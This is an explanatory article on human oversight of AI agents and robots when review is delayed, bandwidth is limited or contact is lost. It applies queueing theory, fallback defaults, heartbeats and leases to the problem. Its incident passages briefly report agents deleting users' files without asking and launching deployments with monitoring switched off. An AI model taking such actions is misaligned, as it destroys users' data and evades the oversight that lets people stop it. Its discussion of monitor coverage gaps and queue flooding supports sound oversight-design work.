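# Human oversight of deployed AI systems when review is delayed, bandwidth is limited or contact is lost

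## How oversight at a distance works and where it can fail

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the supervisor, watches what the system does and steps in when it goes wrong. The supervisor is often somewhere else. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands, edit files and operate other software, work overnight while their owners sleep. Driverless taxis send requests for advice to staff in distant control rooms, and radio signals can take hours to reach a distant spacecraft. The supervisor may receive reports late, receive only some of them, or receive none for a while, and instructions to the system can also be delayed or lost. Engineers dealt with many of these problems in factories, aircraft and space missions long before AI, and much of the evidence comes from those older machines.

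The central quantity is oversight delay, the time from an event in the AI system to when a human decision about it takes effect.

### A request at 2:14 a.m.

A programmer goes to bed at 11 p.m. and leaves a coding agent to tidy up a project on a nearly full disk. At 2:14 a.m. the agent reaches a folder of old experiment results and issues a command to delete it. The settings require a person's permission for that command, so the software holds it and sends a push notification to the programmer's phone, which is on silent. At 7:20 the programmer sits down, finds four requests waiting, and reaches the deletion at 7:35. The programmer spends five minutes checking that a backup exists, then approves the request. The agent's process had shut down during the night, so it restarts from its saved session and deletes the folder at 7:42.

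The times are invented, but the mechanism follows the documentation for agent developers published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A permission request pauses execution, and the pause can last indefinitely. If the wait is likely to outlast the running process, the developer can let the process exit and resume the session later. Such a request is an escalation, meaning that the system asks a human for a decision or information. When the system pauses before an action until a human approves or rejects it, this is called synchronous approval.

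The only harm that night was that the agent lost five and a half hours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input, which creates steady pressure to have agents ask less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes how frequent prompts block the agent and tire people into approving without much thought, but agents have also wiped entire drives.

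Oversight at a distance also depends on the agent sending a request before it acts. In July 2026, Willison (2026) reproduced a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about cases in which the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had given the agent full access without safeguards, and the model deleted the user's home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary directory. An absent supervisor would receive no request in such a case and would discover the deletion only afterwards.

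### The parts of the delay

Oversight delay, *D*, is the total time taken by six steps. The system or a monitor notices the event, and a report travels to the supervisor. The report waits in the backlog, the set of requests and review items that nobody has looked at yet. The supervisor reviews it, the decision travels back, and the system carries it out. The intervention window, *W*, is the time within which a human can still prevent a harm or easily undo it. Oversight is fast enough when *D* is smaller than *W*.

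The overnight deletion looks very different from a car meeting an obstacle or an AI system drafting a contract for a lawyer. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Overnight deletion | Car and obstacle | Draft contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | under 1 second | 0.1 s | none (every draft goes to review) |
| Sending the report | seconds | 0.2 s | seconds |
| Waiting in the backlog | 5 h 21 min | 0 | 26 h |
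| Human review | 5 min | 1.0 s | 2 h |
| Sending the decision | seconds | 0.2 s | seconds |
| Carrying it out | 2 min | 0.2 s | 1 h |
| **Oversight delay** | **about 5 h 28 min** | **1.7 s** | **about 29 h** |
| **Intervention window** | **open while the agent waits** | **1.3 s** | **80 h** |

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when something blocks the road 30 metres ahead. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 12 metres, so it has to begin within the first 18 metres, which the car covers in 1.3 seconds. A remote supervisor already watching the video feed needs 1.7 seconds to get the brakes applied, including 0.4 seconds of network delay, and the car hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h. Even without that delay, the supervisor would have no margin. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, likewise treat emergency braking as too fast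 for anyone to correct, though a person can set the trigger distance or the sensitivity beforehand.

The contract has slack everywhere. The system finishes the draft on Monday at 9 a.m., the lawyer gets to it on Tuesday, and the client signs on Thursday at 5 p.m. Twenty-six hours in a backlog do no harm. A faster network would do no good either, because nearly all of the delay is waiting for a person. (How backlogs grow as requests multiply is a matter of queueing arithmetic.)

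In real incidents, the main delay can come after human review has started. Pistillo and colleagues divide the time into three lags: from an agent's action to an automated monitor's alarm, from the alarm to human review, and from review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the alarm and the start of review both came within minutes, but the run continued for hours before anyone stopped it. If a company published only its alarm times, its response to such an incident would appear much faster than it was.

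The window depends on the action and its surroundings at least as much as on the AI system. Moving a folder to a recycle bin that empties after 30 days gives the supervisor 30 days to restore it, while erasing a folder that has no backup gives no time at all. If the drafting system has permission to email the contract to the other party, the 80 hours end when it sends the email. Designers can therefore often widen the window more easily than they can shorten the delay. Mistakes can also narrow the window. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of agents in a computational biology laboratory, points out that small early errors compound as an agent works, so a supervisor who finds them only after the run may be able to save little of the work.

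Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reject using capability benchmarks to judge how long an agent can safely be left alone, and they seem right to. Some of these benchmarks rate agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. The best-known measure gives the time humans need for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, so it shows how difficult those tasks are rather than how long the agent can safely go unsupervised.

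Supervisors need more than the chance to intervene in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists other requirements, including the authority and skill to intervene and an accurate understanding of the situation. It counts harm from wrong interventions as well as harm from inaction.

### Late, partial or missing

Three conditions can come between a supervisor and a system: delay, limited bandwidth and lost contact.

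When review is delayed, the supervisor receives complete but outdated information. At 7:35, the programmer reads a request that describes the disk as it was at 2:14. If a colleague has added new results to the folder since then, approving the request destroys them, even if approval is sensible based on the information in the request. An approval is stale if it was right when given but is no longer right when the system acts on it.

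When bandwidth is limited, the reviewer sees only part of what the system did. Sometimes the limit is the network, as with a vehicle whose link can carry short text messages but no video. Very often it is the reviewer's attention. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a raw log of 7,230 words, so checking one trivia answer would take roughly half an hour of reading. The same problem exists at the scale of a company. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The network can carry them all, but software has to choose which 50 a person sees, and that person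 can't easily tell what a bad choice left out.

When contact is lost, each side may be unaware of it. Silence from an agent can mean that it is working, has finished or has crashed, or that the connection is down. A July 2026 release note from Anthropic for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists a fix for background sessions that silently stopped partway through a task after the computer went to sleep and woke again. A user who assumed the agent was still working would not have found out otherwise until they checked. Engineers reduce this ambiguity with heartbeats, short messages sent at fixed intervals so that a missing one indicates a possible problem, though heartbeats also have limits.

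An agent's reports to its supervisor and the supervisor's commands to the agent can fail separately. A supervisor who still receives reports but can't send commands may see the agent emptying the wrong folder and be unable to stop it. If only the reports are lost, the stop button still works, but the supervisor has no reason to press it. Passi and Singh make this point about pause buttons in general, which help only users who can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. The agent itself can also cause the loss of reports. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

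Confirmation that a command took effect also depends on the upward path, from the system to the supervisor. A supervisor who sends "stop" and hears nothing cannot tell whether the command got lost or the system stopped and its confirmation got lost. Resending "stop" is harmless, but resending "transfer the money" could transfer it twice.

### Before, during or after the action

Supervisors can also differ in when they do their work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, who followed eight university tutors as they reviewed a teaching chatbot's conversations, take over three timings from Baum and Laux:

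- In synchronous oversight, humans monitor the system in real time and can intervene immediately.
- In asynchronous oversight, humans review its operations periodically, for example in logs or audits.
- In anticipatory oversight, humans shape the space of permitted actions before deployment, or between the cycles in which the system operates.

The tutors worked asynchronously. They read logs of finished conversations, so their feedback could at best improve later ones. In Baum and Laux's definition, asynchronous correction is meant to change the system's future behaviour, because the decision under review has already had its effect.

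The overnight deletion fits none of the three, because all three describe a supervisor who corrects, from outside, a process that would run anyway. Baum and Laux call the human a gate if the system cannot act without approval, and a switch if the system acts unless the human objects in time. The two may look alike on a screen, but if the supervisor falls asleep, the action goes ahead with a switch and not with a gate. Even a gate is not sufficient, since a person who routinely approves every request provides no oversight, as Faas and colleagues note.

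The length of a delay does not determine whether a reviewer can still stop an AI system's action. Suppose an office holds all its AI-written decisions until Friday, when a clerk reads them and releases the good ones. This is batch review, in which people collect items and examine them together at intervals. Baum and Laux classify it as synchronous "with latency" because the clerk can still stop each decision before it takes effect. Many engineers would call it asynchronous review, a broader term for any examination that happens later, whether the system is waiting, is doing other work or has already acted. The broader term is useful for describing queues, but it does not specify whether the action has already happened, which is what a supervisor most needs to know.

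As *D* grows past *W*, synchronous oversight fails first. Asynchronous review can still improve the next run. Anticipatory oversight needs no link at the moment of action, so it suits emergency braking, but it covers only situations that someone foresaw.

### When no answer comes

Someone has to decide in advance what the system does by default if no human answers in time. It can stop, continue, finish the current step, or switch to a safe state.

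Stopping is a cautious choice for a machine that sits safely without power, but a bad one for a machine that has to balance. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, gives the example of a legged robot that freezes mid-stride and may fall. Industrial standards recognise several ways to stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts it and leaves the power on. Even a controlled halt is uncertain for a humanoid robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that the outcome depends on the phase of the step, and that the control software must then keep holding the pose, whereas an ordinary machine needs neither energy nor computation to stay at rest. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains a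 controller to bring a robot to a stable stand, along with estimators used to determine whether the robot can still stop or should fall in a damped way instead. In simulation, the controller stopped the robot successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, which leaves more than 6,000 failures.

Stopping partway through a task can also do harm in software. If an agent halts after deleting the old copy of a database but before writing the new one, its owner is worse off than if the agent had never started or had carried on.

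Continuing without an answer keeps the work moving, and for some tasks it is plainly right. Fortune (2026) reported the view that always-on agents suit low-risk jobs where mistakes do little harm, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight for interesting tidbits. Continuing causes problems when the unanswered question matters. For a while in mid-2026, Claude Code answered its own clarifying questions if the user stayed silent for 60 seconds. This had a reasonable motive, because work otherwise stops whenever the user steps away, as Tsukuboshi (2026) describes in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. The timer never applied to permission requests, so it would not have approved the deletion at 2:14. But nocode.tech pointed out that many teams switch permission prompts off, which left the clarifying question as their only check. In July Anthropic made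 waiting the default and the timer optional. Users of Cursor, a rival code editor, had met similar behaviour in June, and the forum report *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* included a request for a way to make the agent wait however long the reply took.

Finishing the current step before stopping avoids leaving a database half-written, but whether it is safe depends on what counts as a step. If the step is "delete these 40,000 files", finishing it causes harm.

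A system can retreat to a safe state only if one exists and the system can reach it unaided. According to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a robot should therefore stay in states from which its fallback controller can reliably bring it to a stable posture, because an emergency stop can come at any time, including through a communication failure. For software, retreat usually means rolling back to an earlier version, which cannot undo actions such as sending an email that the recipient has already read. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that rollbacks will help much against consequential, irreversible actions.

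Designers can mix these defaults. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that an agent hold the action that needs approval and continue with the parts of its plan that don't depend on it. The overnight agent could have spent five hours on the rest of the project if the software had correctly identified which tasks didn't involve the folder. For robots, Gao and colleagues describe escalating fallbacks, from a small correction of the movement to controlled braking to cutting the power. They prioritize responses that don't rely on the component that has just failed, since a drone that has lost satellite positioning, for example, can't use it to fly home.

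## How waiting time grows when reviewers are few

How often an AI system has to fall back on its default action depends largely on how long its requests wait for a person. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why that wait can grow much faster than the number of requests. A reviewer who easily keeps up with 8 requests an hour may fall hours behind at 9.9.

The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of requests that reach the reviewers per hour. The service rate, μ, is the number that one reviewer can decide in an hour of uninterrupted work. For a single reviewer, the utilisation, ρ = λ/μ, is the share of time that the reviewer is busy.

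Little's law connects the length of a queue to the wait. If *N* is the average number of requests waiting and *T* is the average wait, then

*N* = λ × *T*

If 8 requests arrive an hour and each waits half an hour, about 4 are waiting at a typical moment, because those are the ones that arrived in the last half hour. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of review, as long as the queue isn't growing indefinitely. Supervisors can also use it to estimate waiting times. If 40 requests are waiting and reviewers clear 20 an hour, a new request will wait about two hours.

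### One reviewer

Suppose one person can review 10 requests an hour, an average of 6 minutes each, and 8 arrive each hour. If they came exactly 7.5 minutes apart and each took exactly 6 minutes to review, none would wait. But real requests bunch together. If four arrive at 10:40, at least three have to wait, even if the reviewer was idle at 10:00.

The standard formula assumes that requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Under those assumptions the formula follows from Little's law. Let *n* be the average number of requests that a new one finds ahead of it, including the one under review. The new request has to sit through *n* reviews and then its own, so it spends (*n* + 1)/μ in the system. By Little's law, *n* also equals λ times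 that total. Solving the two equations gives a total of 1/(μ − λ), and subtracting the request's own review leaves the wait:

*T* = ρ / (μ − λ)

At 8 arrivals an hour, the average wait is 0.8/2 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, it is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 hours, or 114 minutes. The reviewer has about 19% more work, but the wait is almost five times as long, and the average queue grows from about 3 requests to 18. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing, so the wait has no stable average.

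The spread of review times matters as well. If *v* is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean, the wait becomes

*T* = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*)/2 × 1/μ

The exponential distribution has *v* = 1, which gives the earlier formula. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, *v* would be 0 and both waits would halve, to 12 and 57 minutes.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows how AI help can shorten tasks on average and still lengthen waits. In the paper's main example, a team takes an average of 1 hour to do a task by hand, with little variation (*v* = 0.10). Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that slips through and returns as repair work, which takes about 2 hours 20 minutes on average. With AI, the average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but *v* rises to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is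 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it.

Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the wait becomes shorter with AI than by hand. A team working by hand is then so close to overload that any saving in average time shortens the wait a lot. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is about 5 hours by hand and 3 with AI. At 1.1 tasks an hour, a team working by hand can't keep up, but the queue stabilises once more than about 61% of tasks go through the AI route. This happens only because checking and repair together still take less time than manual work.

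The result applies only to the time before someone starts on a task. At one task every two hours, the total time from arrival to completion is about 93 minutes either way. Bartolucci and Vivo's numbers are illustrative. They assume Poisson arrivals, one pooled team and a fixed skill at finding errors, which means that reviewers catch more by spending longer on a draft and never get tired.

### Several reviewers

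When *c* reviewers share one queue, utilisation is ρ = λ/(*c*μ), and the average wait is the probability *P* that a new request finds everyone busy, divided by the team's spare capacity:

*T* = *P* / (*c*μ − λ)

Call centres work out *P* with the Erlang C formula. Let *a* = λ/μ, which is the average number of reviewers busy at once. Then

*B* = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) × 1/(1 − ρ)

*P* = *B* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)! + *B*)

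The terms before *B* in the denominator are the relative frequencies of having no reviewers busy, one busy, two busy and so on, up to all but one. *B* covers every case in which no reviewer is free. With a single reviewer, *P* equals ρ and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

The table gives average waits when each reviewer can handle 10 requests an hour. The figures are illustrative.

| Utilisation | 1 reviewer | 2 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
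|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 min | 2 min | 3 s |
| 80% | 24 min | 11 min | 74 s |
| 95% | 114 min | 56 min | 10 min |

Requests wait far less when ten reviewers share a queue than when each has their own, because someone is usually free. This advantage depends on any reviewer being able to take any request. If only one of the ten understands database migrations, requests involving them wait as long as they would with a single reviewer.

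Large pools of remote operators can look efficient. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, reports an estimate that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each automated vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But the estimate assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another. If a government used a measure such as false road closures to immobilise every car in Boston, about 147,000 vehicles could need a remote driver at once, more than seven times the number of operators estimated for the whole country.

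### A surge of requests

Requests tend to arrive together when they have a common cause, such as the power cut that stalled driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025. The formulas for average waits don't apply then, but subtracting the number of requests handled from the number received still gives the backlog.

Suppose 70 reviewers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 140 a minute. Normally 100 a minute arrive, and hardly any wait. Then something goes wrong, and 200 a minute arrive for half an hour. The backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 1,800. A request that arrives at that point waits 1,800/140, or about 13 minutes, for a 30-second review. When arrivals drop back to 100 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute, so clearing it takes another 45 minutes. Half an hour of trouble has then caused an hour and a quarter of delays. These figures are illustrative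 too, but in general the delays continue after the trouble ends and affect many requests that arrive later.

The time needed to clear a backlog depends on how much spare capacity there is in normal times. If the usual rate were 130 a minute, the same backlog would take three hours to clear. Twenty extra reviewers, a 29% increase in staff, would raise capacity to 180 a minute, cut the peak backlog from 1,800 to 600 and reduce the longest wait by about three-quarters, to just over 3 minutes. However, most of the extra reviewers would have little to do on an ordinary day.

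### When the wait is too long to help

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) applies the several-reviewer formula to AI agents. It proposes a software design that checks an agent's actions against declared rules and sends some of them to a person. Besanson counts an escalation as a failure if the expected wait extends past the point when the cost of undoing the action starts to grow. The designer then has to add reviewers, change what triggers escalation or block that type of action. While the agent is running, the software treats an action as denied if nobody has answered by the deadline. In the worked example, the software holds an agent's order of €50,000 or more for 600 seconds, then refuses it if nobody has answered.

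Besanson's reason for refusing is a good one. If silence counted as approval, the check would disappear exactly when reviewers were busiest.

Comparing the average wait with the deadline is too lenient a test, though. Besanson's simulated purchasing department has two reviewers who take 6 minutes per decision on average and are busy about 42% of the time. By the formula above, a request waits an average of only 77 seconds before someone opens it. But because waits and review times both vary, about 26% of requests would still have no decision at the 600-second limit under the same assumptions. A designer should therefore limit the share of requests that miss the deadline as well as the average wait. One of Besanson's remedies, a stricter trigger for escalation, helps if the agent asks earlier but lengthens the queue if the agent only asks more often.

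The rule measures how long an action stays reversible, so it does worse when the harm comes from not acting. Suppose an agent that guards a company's network detects a file server encrypting its files, a sign of ransomware, and requests permission to disconnect it. Staff could reconnect the server at any time, so the window is very long by Besanson's definition, and the request could sit in the queue for hours while the encryption continues. A short deadline wouldn't help, because once it passed, the software would refuse the disconnection and the encryption would still continue.

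In an invented example, the alarm is right nine times in ten, disconnecting a healthy server costs €2,000, and leaving ransomware running costs €200,000. Going ahead without an answer then has an expected cost of €200, while refusing has an expected cost of €180,000. Besanson's cost model would not capture this difference because it counts a wrongly blocked action only as lost throughput.

One of the uses Besanson lists is an AI system that decides on access to essential services and has to escalate before it denies someone. If nobody answers, the software blocks the denial but doesn't grant the service, so the applicant still goes without it.

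Refusal is still a sensible default for purchases, deletions and outgoing messages, where the main harm from a delay is lost time. For each other type of action, the designer should compare the harm of a wrong action with the harm of a wrong refusal and set the default before deployment.

### Whether to ask when the queue is long

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, arrive at nearly the opposite default. In their model, an AI system gives each case a risk score between 0 and 1, then either decides the case alone or sends it to a human. Each case sent to a human incurs a fee and a penalty for the delay it adds to the rest of the queue. That penalty rises as the backlog grows, so the best policy sends fewer cases to humans and lets the AI decide more of them alone.

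Wang and Rachev's simulation uses an expected error cost of 50*s*² for a case with score *s* that the AI decides alone, and a review fee of 2. If the queue is empty and there is no delay cost, humans should see every case with a score of 0.2 or more, because 50 × 0.2² = 2. If a long queue adds a delay cost of 16, the threshold rises to 0.6, and the AI decides many cases that a human would have seen if the queue were empty. If the AI then becomes less reliable and its error cost doubles to 100*s*², the threshold falls to about 0.42. They prove that lower reliability lowers the threshold only when the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion, because a less reliable AI also sends more cases to the queue.

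In the simulation, this policy cut total costs by 55% compared with a fixed bar, and severe errors fell from 41% to 2.5%. However, the fixed bar was a weak baseline because it sent reviewers fewer cases than they could have handled. Its average queue held 0.22 cases, against about 6 under the best policy. Nearly all the savings came from accounting for queue length. A policy that did this but ignored changes in the AI's reliability had total costs only about 4% higher than the best policy.

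Changing the threshold for human review can't solve every shortage of reviewers. Some cases are too risky for the AI to decide alone under the organisation's safety limit. If those cases arrive faster than humans can review them, Wang and Rachev prove that the queue must grow without bound or the AI must break the limit. The remedy is more reviewers or fewer cases. The paper is inconsistent about the capacity of its simulated team, which it gives as 7.5 cases a minute, although five reviewers handling 1.2 cases a minute each would review only 6. If 7 cases a minute required human review, the team could keep up at the stated capacity but not at the calculated one.

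Letting the AI act alone when reviewers are overloaded seems reasonable for content moderation, which Wang and Rachev simulate, because there are many cases and most single mistakes do little harm. It would be a bad way to decide whether to delete a database that has no backup, unless the safety limit reserves all such actions for humans. This policy also gives an attacker a reason to flood the queue.

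An operator may not know at first how reliable the AI is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which only answers referred to an expert are checked, and the result arrives only after the expert reaches them in the queue. The best rule again depends on the backlog. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and a referral carries a penalty of 2, counting the delay to others, an expert should see every answer that is less than 80% likely to be right. If a longer queue raises the referral penalty to 5, the cut-off drops to 50%. The paper's algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy plausible given the evidence so far, so it refers more answers at the start. Otherwise, a few lucky answers could make the AI look more accurate than it is, and the system would stop referring answers and get no further evidence to correct the estimate. In a test on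 medical exam questions, taking account of the queue lowered penalties when experts were slow, and made no difference when they could clear each question before the next one arrived.

Bartolucci and Vivo calculate which AI drafts a reviewer should check when time spent on one draft delays all the others. In one example, the reviewer checks drafts with at least an 11% chance of error, but the cut-off rises to 33% when risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens. So as doubtful drafts become more common, reviewers let more of them through unchecked, even when they aren't lazy or tired.

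All of these models make favourable assumptions about human reviewers. Wang and Rachev assume that human decisions are perfect however long the queue gets, and Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption in a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. If the software escalates every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it escalates only 64% of actions, 42% get through, even though the software lets some dangerous actions pass without review. Escalating fewer actions was safer with this fatigue curve, but Turan assumed the curve, and only experiments on real reviewers can show how steep it is.

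### Capping the reviewers' workload

An organisation can protect its reviewers by capping how much they review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proves that such a cap keeps their workload within the limit, however much work arrives. The backlog can still grow without limit. Suppose examiners spend at most 100 hours a week on reviews and carry unfinished work over to the next week. If 110 hours of work arrive every week, the backlog grows by 10 hours a week. After a year it stands at 520 hours, so a new item waits more than five weeks. A cap can preserve careful review, but it causes delays unless the organisation also limits what enters the queue.

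Naito also shows that if the work grows by a steady 30% a year, hiring enough reviewers to double a fixed review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Keeping the backlog bounded under such growth means admitting an ever smaller share of the work to review.

Naito writes about patents, court filings and peer review, where anyone can submit. A company that runs its own agents has more control, because it can slow them down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue. Above that limit, the system should add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. If each agent waits for an answer after sending a request, 50 agents can never have more than 50 requests waiting. A shortage of reviewers then leaves agents idle, which costs money but makes the shortage easy to notice.

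### Reviewing in batches or by sample

When a system acts first and a person checks later, the backlog consists of actions that have already happened. For example, if an agent performs 120 actions an hour, 1% of them faulty, and a reviewer checks all the actions every 8 hours, each batch contains 960 actions and, on average, 9.6 faults. With the faults spread evenly over the 8 hours, their mean age when the batch closes is 4 hours. Reviewing every 4 hours would halve both the number of faults per batch and their mean age.

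These figures leave out review time. At 30 seconds per action, 960 actions take 8 hours to read. If the reviewer goes through them in order, every fault is 8 hours old when the reviewer reaches it, and the next batch is ready as soon as this one is finished. If a fault can be easily undone for only 6 hours, this reviewer is always too late, even though most faults seemed likely to be caught in time based on the mean age of 4 hours.

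Sampling reduces the work but misses faults. If the reviewer looks at a random 10% of actions and recognises every fault among them, the first one found is, on average, about the tenth to occur. At 1.2 faults an hour, that takes more than 8 hours, plus the wait for the batch to close. There is a 12% chance that the sample misses 20 faults in a row. There is also a 38% chance that the sample from a given batch contains no faults, so a clean sample of 96 actions is weak evidence that the agent made no mistakes.

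This matters less if the agent keeps making the same mistake, because finding one example lets the reviewer search for the rest. If the faults are unrelated, finding one barely helps the reviewer find the others, and nine out of ten remain. Pistillo and colleagues' figures imply that a person reads one in 2,000 flagged transcripts at Anthropic. If those transcripts were chosen at random, about 2,000 serious cases would go unread for each one read.

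## What can be guaranteed when messages are lost or bandwidth is small

Adding reviewers shortens a queue but doesn't help when a request or a stop command is lost on the way. If a link can drop messages, no set of rules can ensure that the supervisor and the AI system always agree on what has happened. The supervisor can still be sure that the system will have stopped by a known time if the system's permission to act expires automatically.

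### Why acknowledgements never settle the matter

The result about agreement comes from the Two Generals problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray popularised. Two generals camp on separate hills and win only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture. If general A sends "attack at dawn", A doesn't know whether the message arrived until general B acknowledges it. B then doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived. A could acknowledge that too, but whoever sends the last message never knows whether it arrived.

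*Simple Majority Consensus in Networks with Unreliable Communication* (2021) gives a short proof, slightly expanded here, that no finite exchange of messages is enough. Suppose that some fixed rules ensure that the generals always act alike and sometimes lead them to attack. Among the cases where they attack, consider the one in which the fewest messages arrive.

1. Look at the last message that arrives. Its sender hears nothing afterwards, so everything would look the same to the sender if the enemy had captured that messenger.
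2. The sender therefore attacks either way.
3. Now suppose the enemy does capture that messenger and every later one. The rules keep the generals together, so the other general must attack too.
4. This is an attack with one message fewer, which contradicts the choice of the case with the fewest.

A and B can guarantee a joint attack only if they attack without exchanging any messages, which means B attacks without having heard A's plan. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* describes the same obstacle in terms of knowledge. Each delivered message adds one level of "A knows that B knows", but a guaranteed joint attack requires infinitely many levels.

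The same is true of a stop command and its acknowledgement, but the consequences are often mild, because a system can usually stop without knowing whether its supervisor has received the acknowledgement. Suppose a technician enters a robot's work area only after receiving the message "stopped". If that message is lost, the robot has still stopped and the technician keeps waiting outside, which is inconvenient but safe.

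The result is a serious problem when both kinds of mismatch are harmful. Suppose an agent controls the cooling of a server hall and a human wants to take over. If the agent gives up control before the human takes over, nobody is cooling the servers. If the human starts before the agent stops, the two may send conflicting commands. No exchange of messages rules out both, so the designer has to choose which to risk.

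Repeating a message makes the risk of losing it small. If a link loses 5% of messages independently, the chance of losing all three copies of a "stop" message is 1 in 8,000. But as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out, the probability of loss is often hard to estimate in practice, and three copies sent during an outage would all be lost.

### Heartbeats and false alarms

Silence is easier to interpret if the system sends heartbeats, but the supervisor's software still needs a threshold for how much silence counts as lost contact. Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat every 2 seconds, or 43,200 a day, the link loses 5% of them independently, and the software reports lost contact after three misses in a row. A false alarm starts whenever one heartbeat arrives and the next three don't. The probability of this is 0.95 × 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,400, so a link that is working normally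 produces about five false alarms a day.

Requiring five misses lowers the probability to 0.95 × 0.05⁵ and reduces false alarms to about one every 78 days. The software then takes up to 10 seconds to detect a real loss, instead of 6. The improvement seems well worth the delay, though a company running 1,000 such agents would still get about 13 false alarms a day.

Raising the alarm threshold from three missed heartbeats to five cuts alarms by a factor of 400 if losses are independent, but real losses tend to come together, for example when a vehicle enters a tunnel or a router restarts. Suppose the average loss is still 5%, but after one missing heartbeat the next is missing with a probability of 80%. The link still loses 2,160 heartbeats a day, now in about 432 outages that last five heartbeats on average. Of these outages, 64% reach three misses and 41% reach five, so the software raises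 about 276 alarms a day with the lower threshold and 177 with the higher one, a reduction of only about a third. Average loss is therefore a poor basis for setting the threshold, and the designer needs to know how long outages last.

When these alarms go off, the link really is down for a few seconds, but the agent is fine and may still be working. That matters if the alarm causes the agent to be replaced. In *HearthNet* (2026), a design for AI agents that run a smart home, a coordinating agent marks another agent as unresponsive if its heartbeat is missing for two consecutive intervals, 60 seconds by default. The coordinator may then pass the unfinished task to another agent. If the unresponsive agent is only cut off, two agents could be operating the same door lock.

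A heartbeat is also weak evidence of good behaviour. It shows that the process sending it was running and that the path to the supervisor worked. An agent could keep sending heartbeats on schedule while deleting the wrong files. The agent also can't tell from its own heartbeats that its supervisor has lost the ability to stop it, so it needs a regular signal from the supervisor to detect that.

### Leases

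A lease is permission to act that lapses at a set time unless the supervisor renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. In their example, a workstation gets a 10-second lease on a program file and can use its own copy during that time without checking with the server. Anyone who wants to install a new version must wait until the workstation approves or, if it can't be reached, until the lease runs out.

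For an AI agent with a 60-second lease, the same mechanism could work like this:

1. The agent asks for permission, and the supervisor's software grants it for 60 seconds.
2. Before each action, the agent checks that the lease is still valid.
3. Every 15 seconds the agent asks for a renewal, which starts a new 60 seconds.
4. To stop the agent, the supervisor sends "stop" and refuses further renewals. If "stop" arrives, the agent stops at once. If it gets lost, the agent stops when the lease runs out.
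5. A supervisor who hears nothing waits for the full term of the last renewal, plus a margin for clock error, and can then bring in a replacement.

This is consistent with the Two Generals result. The supervisor still can't know whether the last renewal arrived and has to assume that it did. But stopping now depends on elapsed time, which both sides can measure, instead of on a message.

Gray and Cheriton calculate the usable term of a lease as the granted term minus the delivery time and an allowance for clock error. If the granted term is 60 seconds, delivery takes half a second and the allowance is 1 second, the agent can use 58.5 seconds. If delivery takes longer than the term, the lease expires before it arrives, so distant systems need long leases. When delivery times are unpredictable, the agent can count the term from when it sent its request, which is always earlier than the grant.

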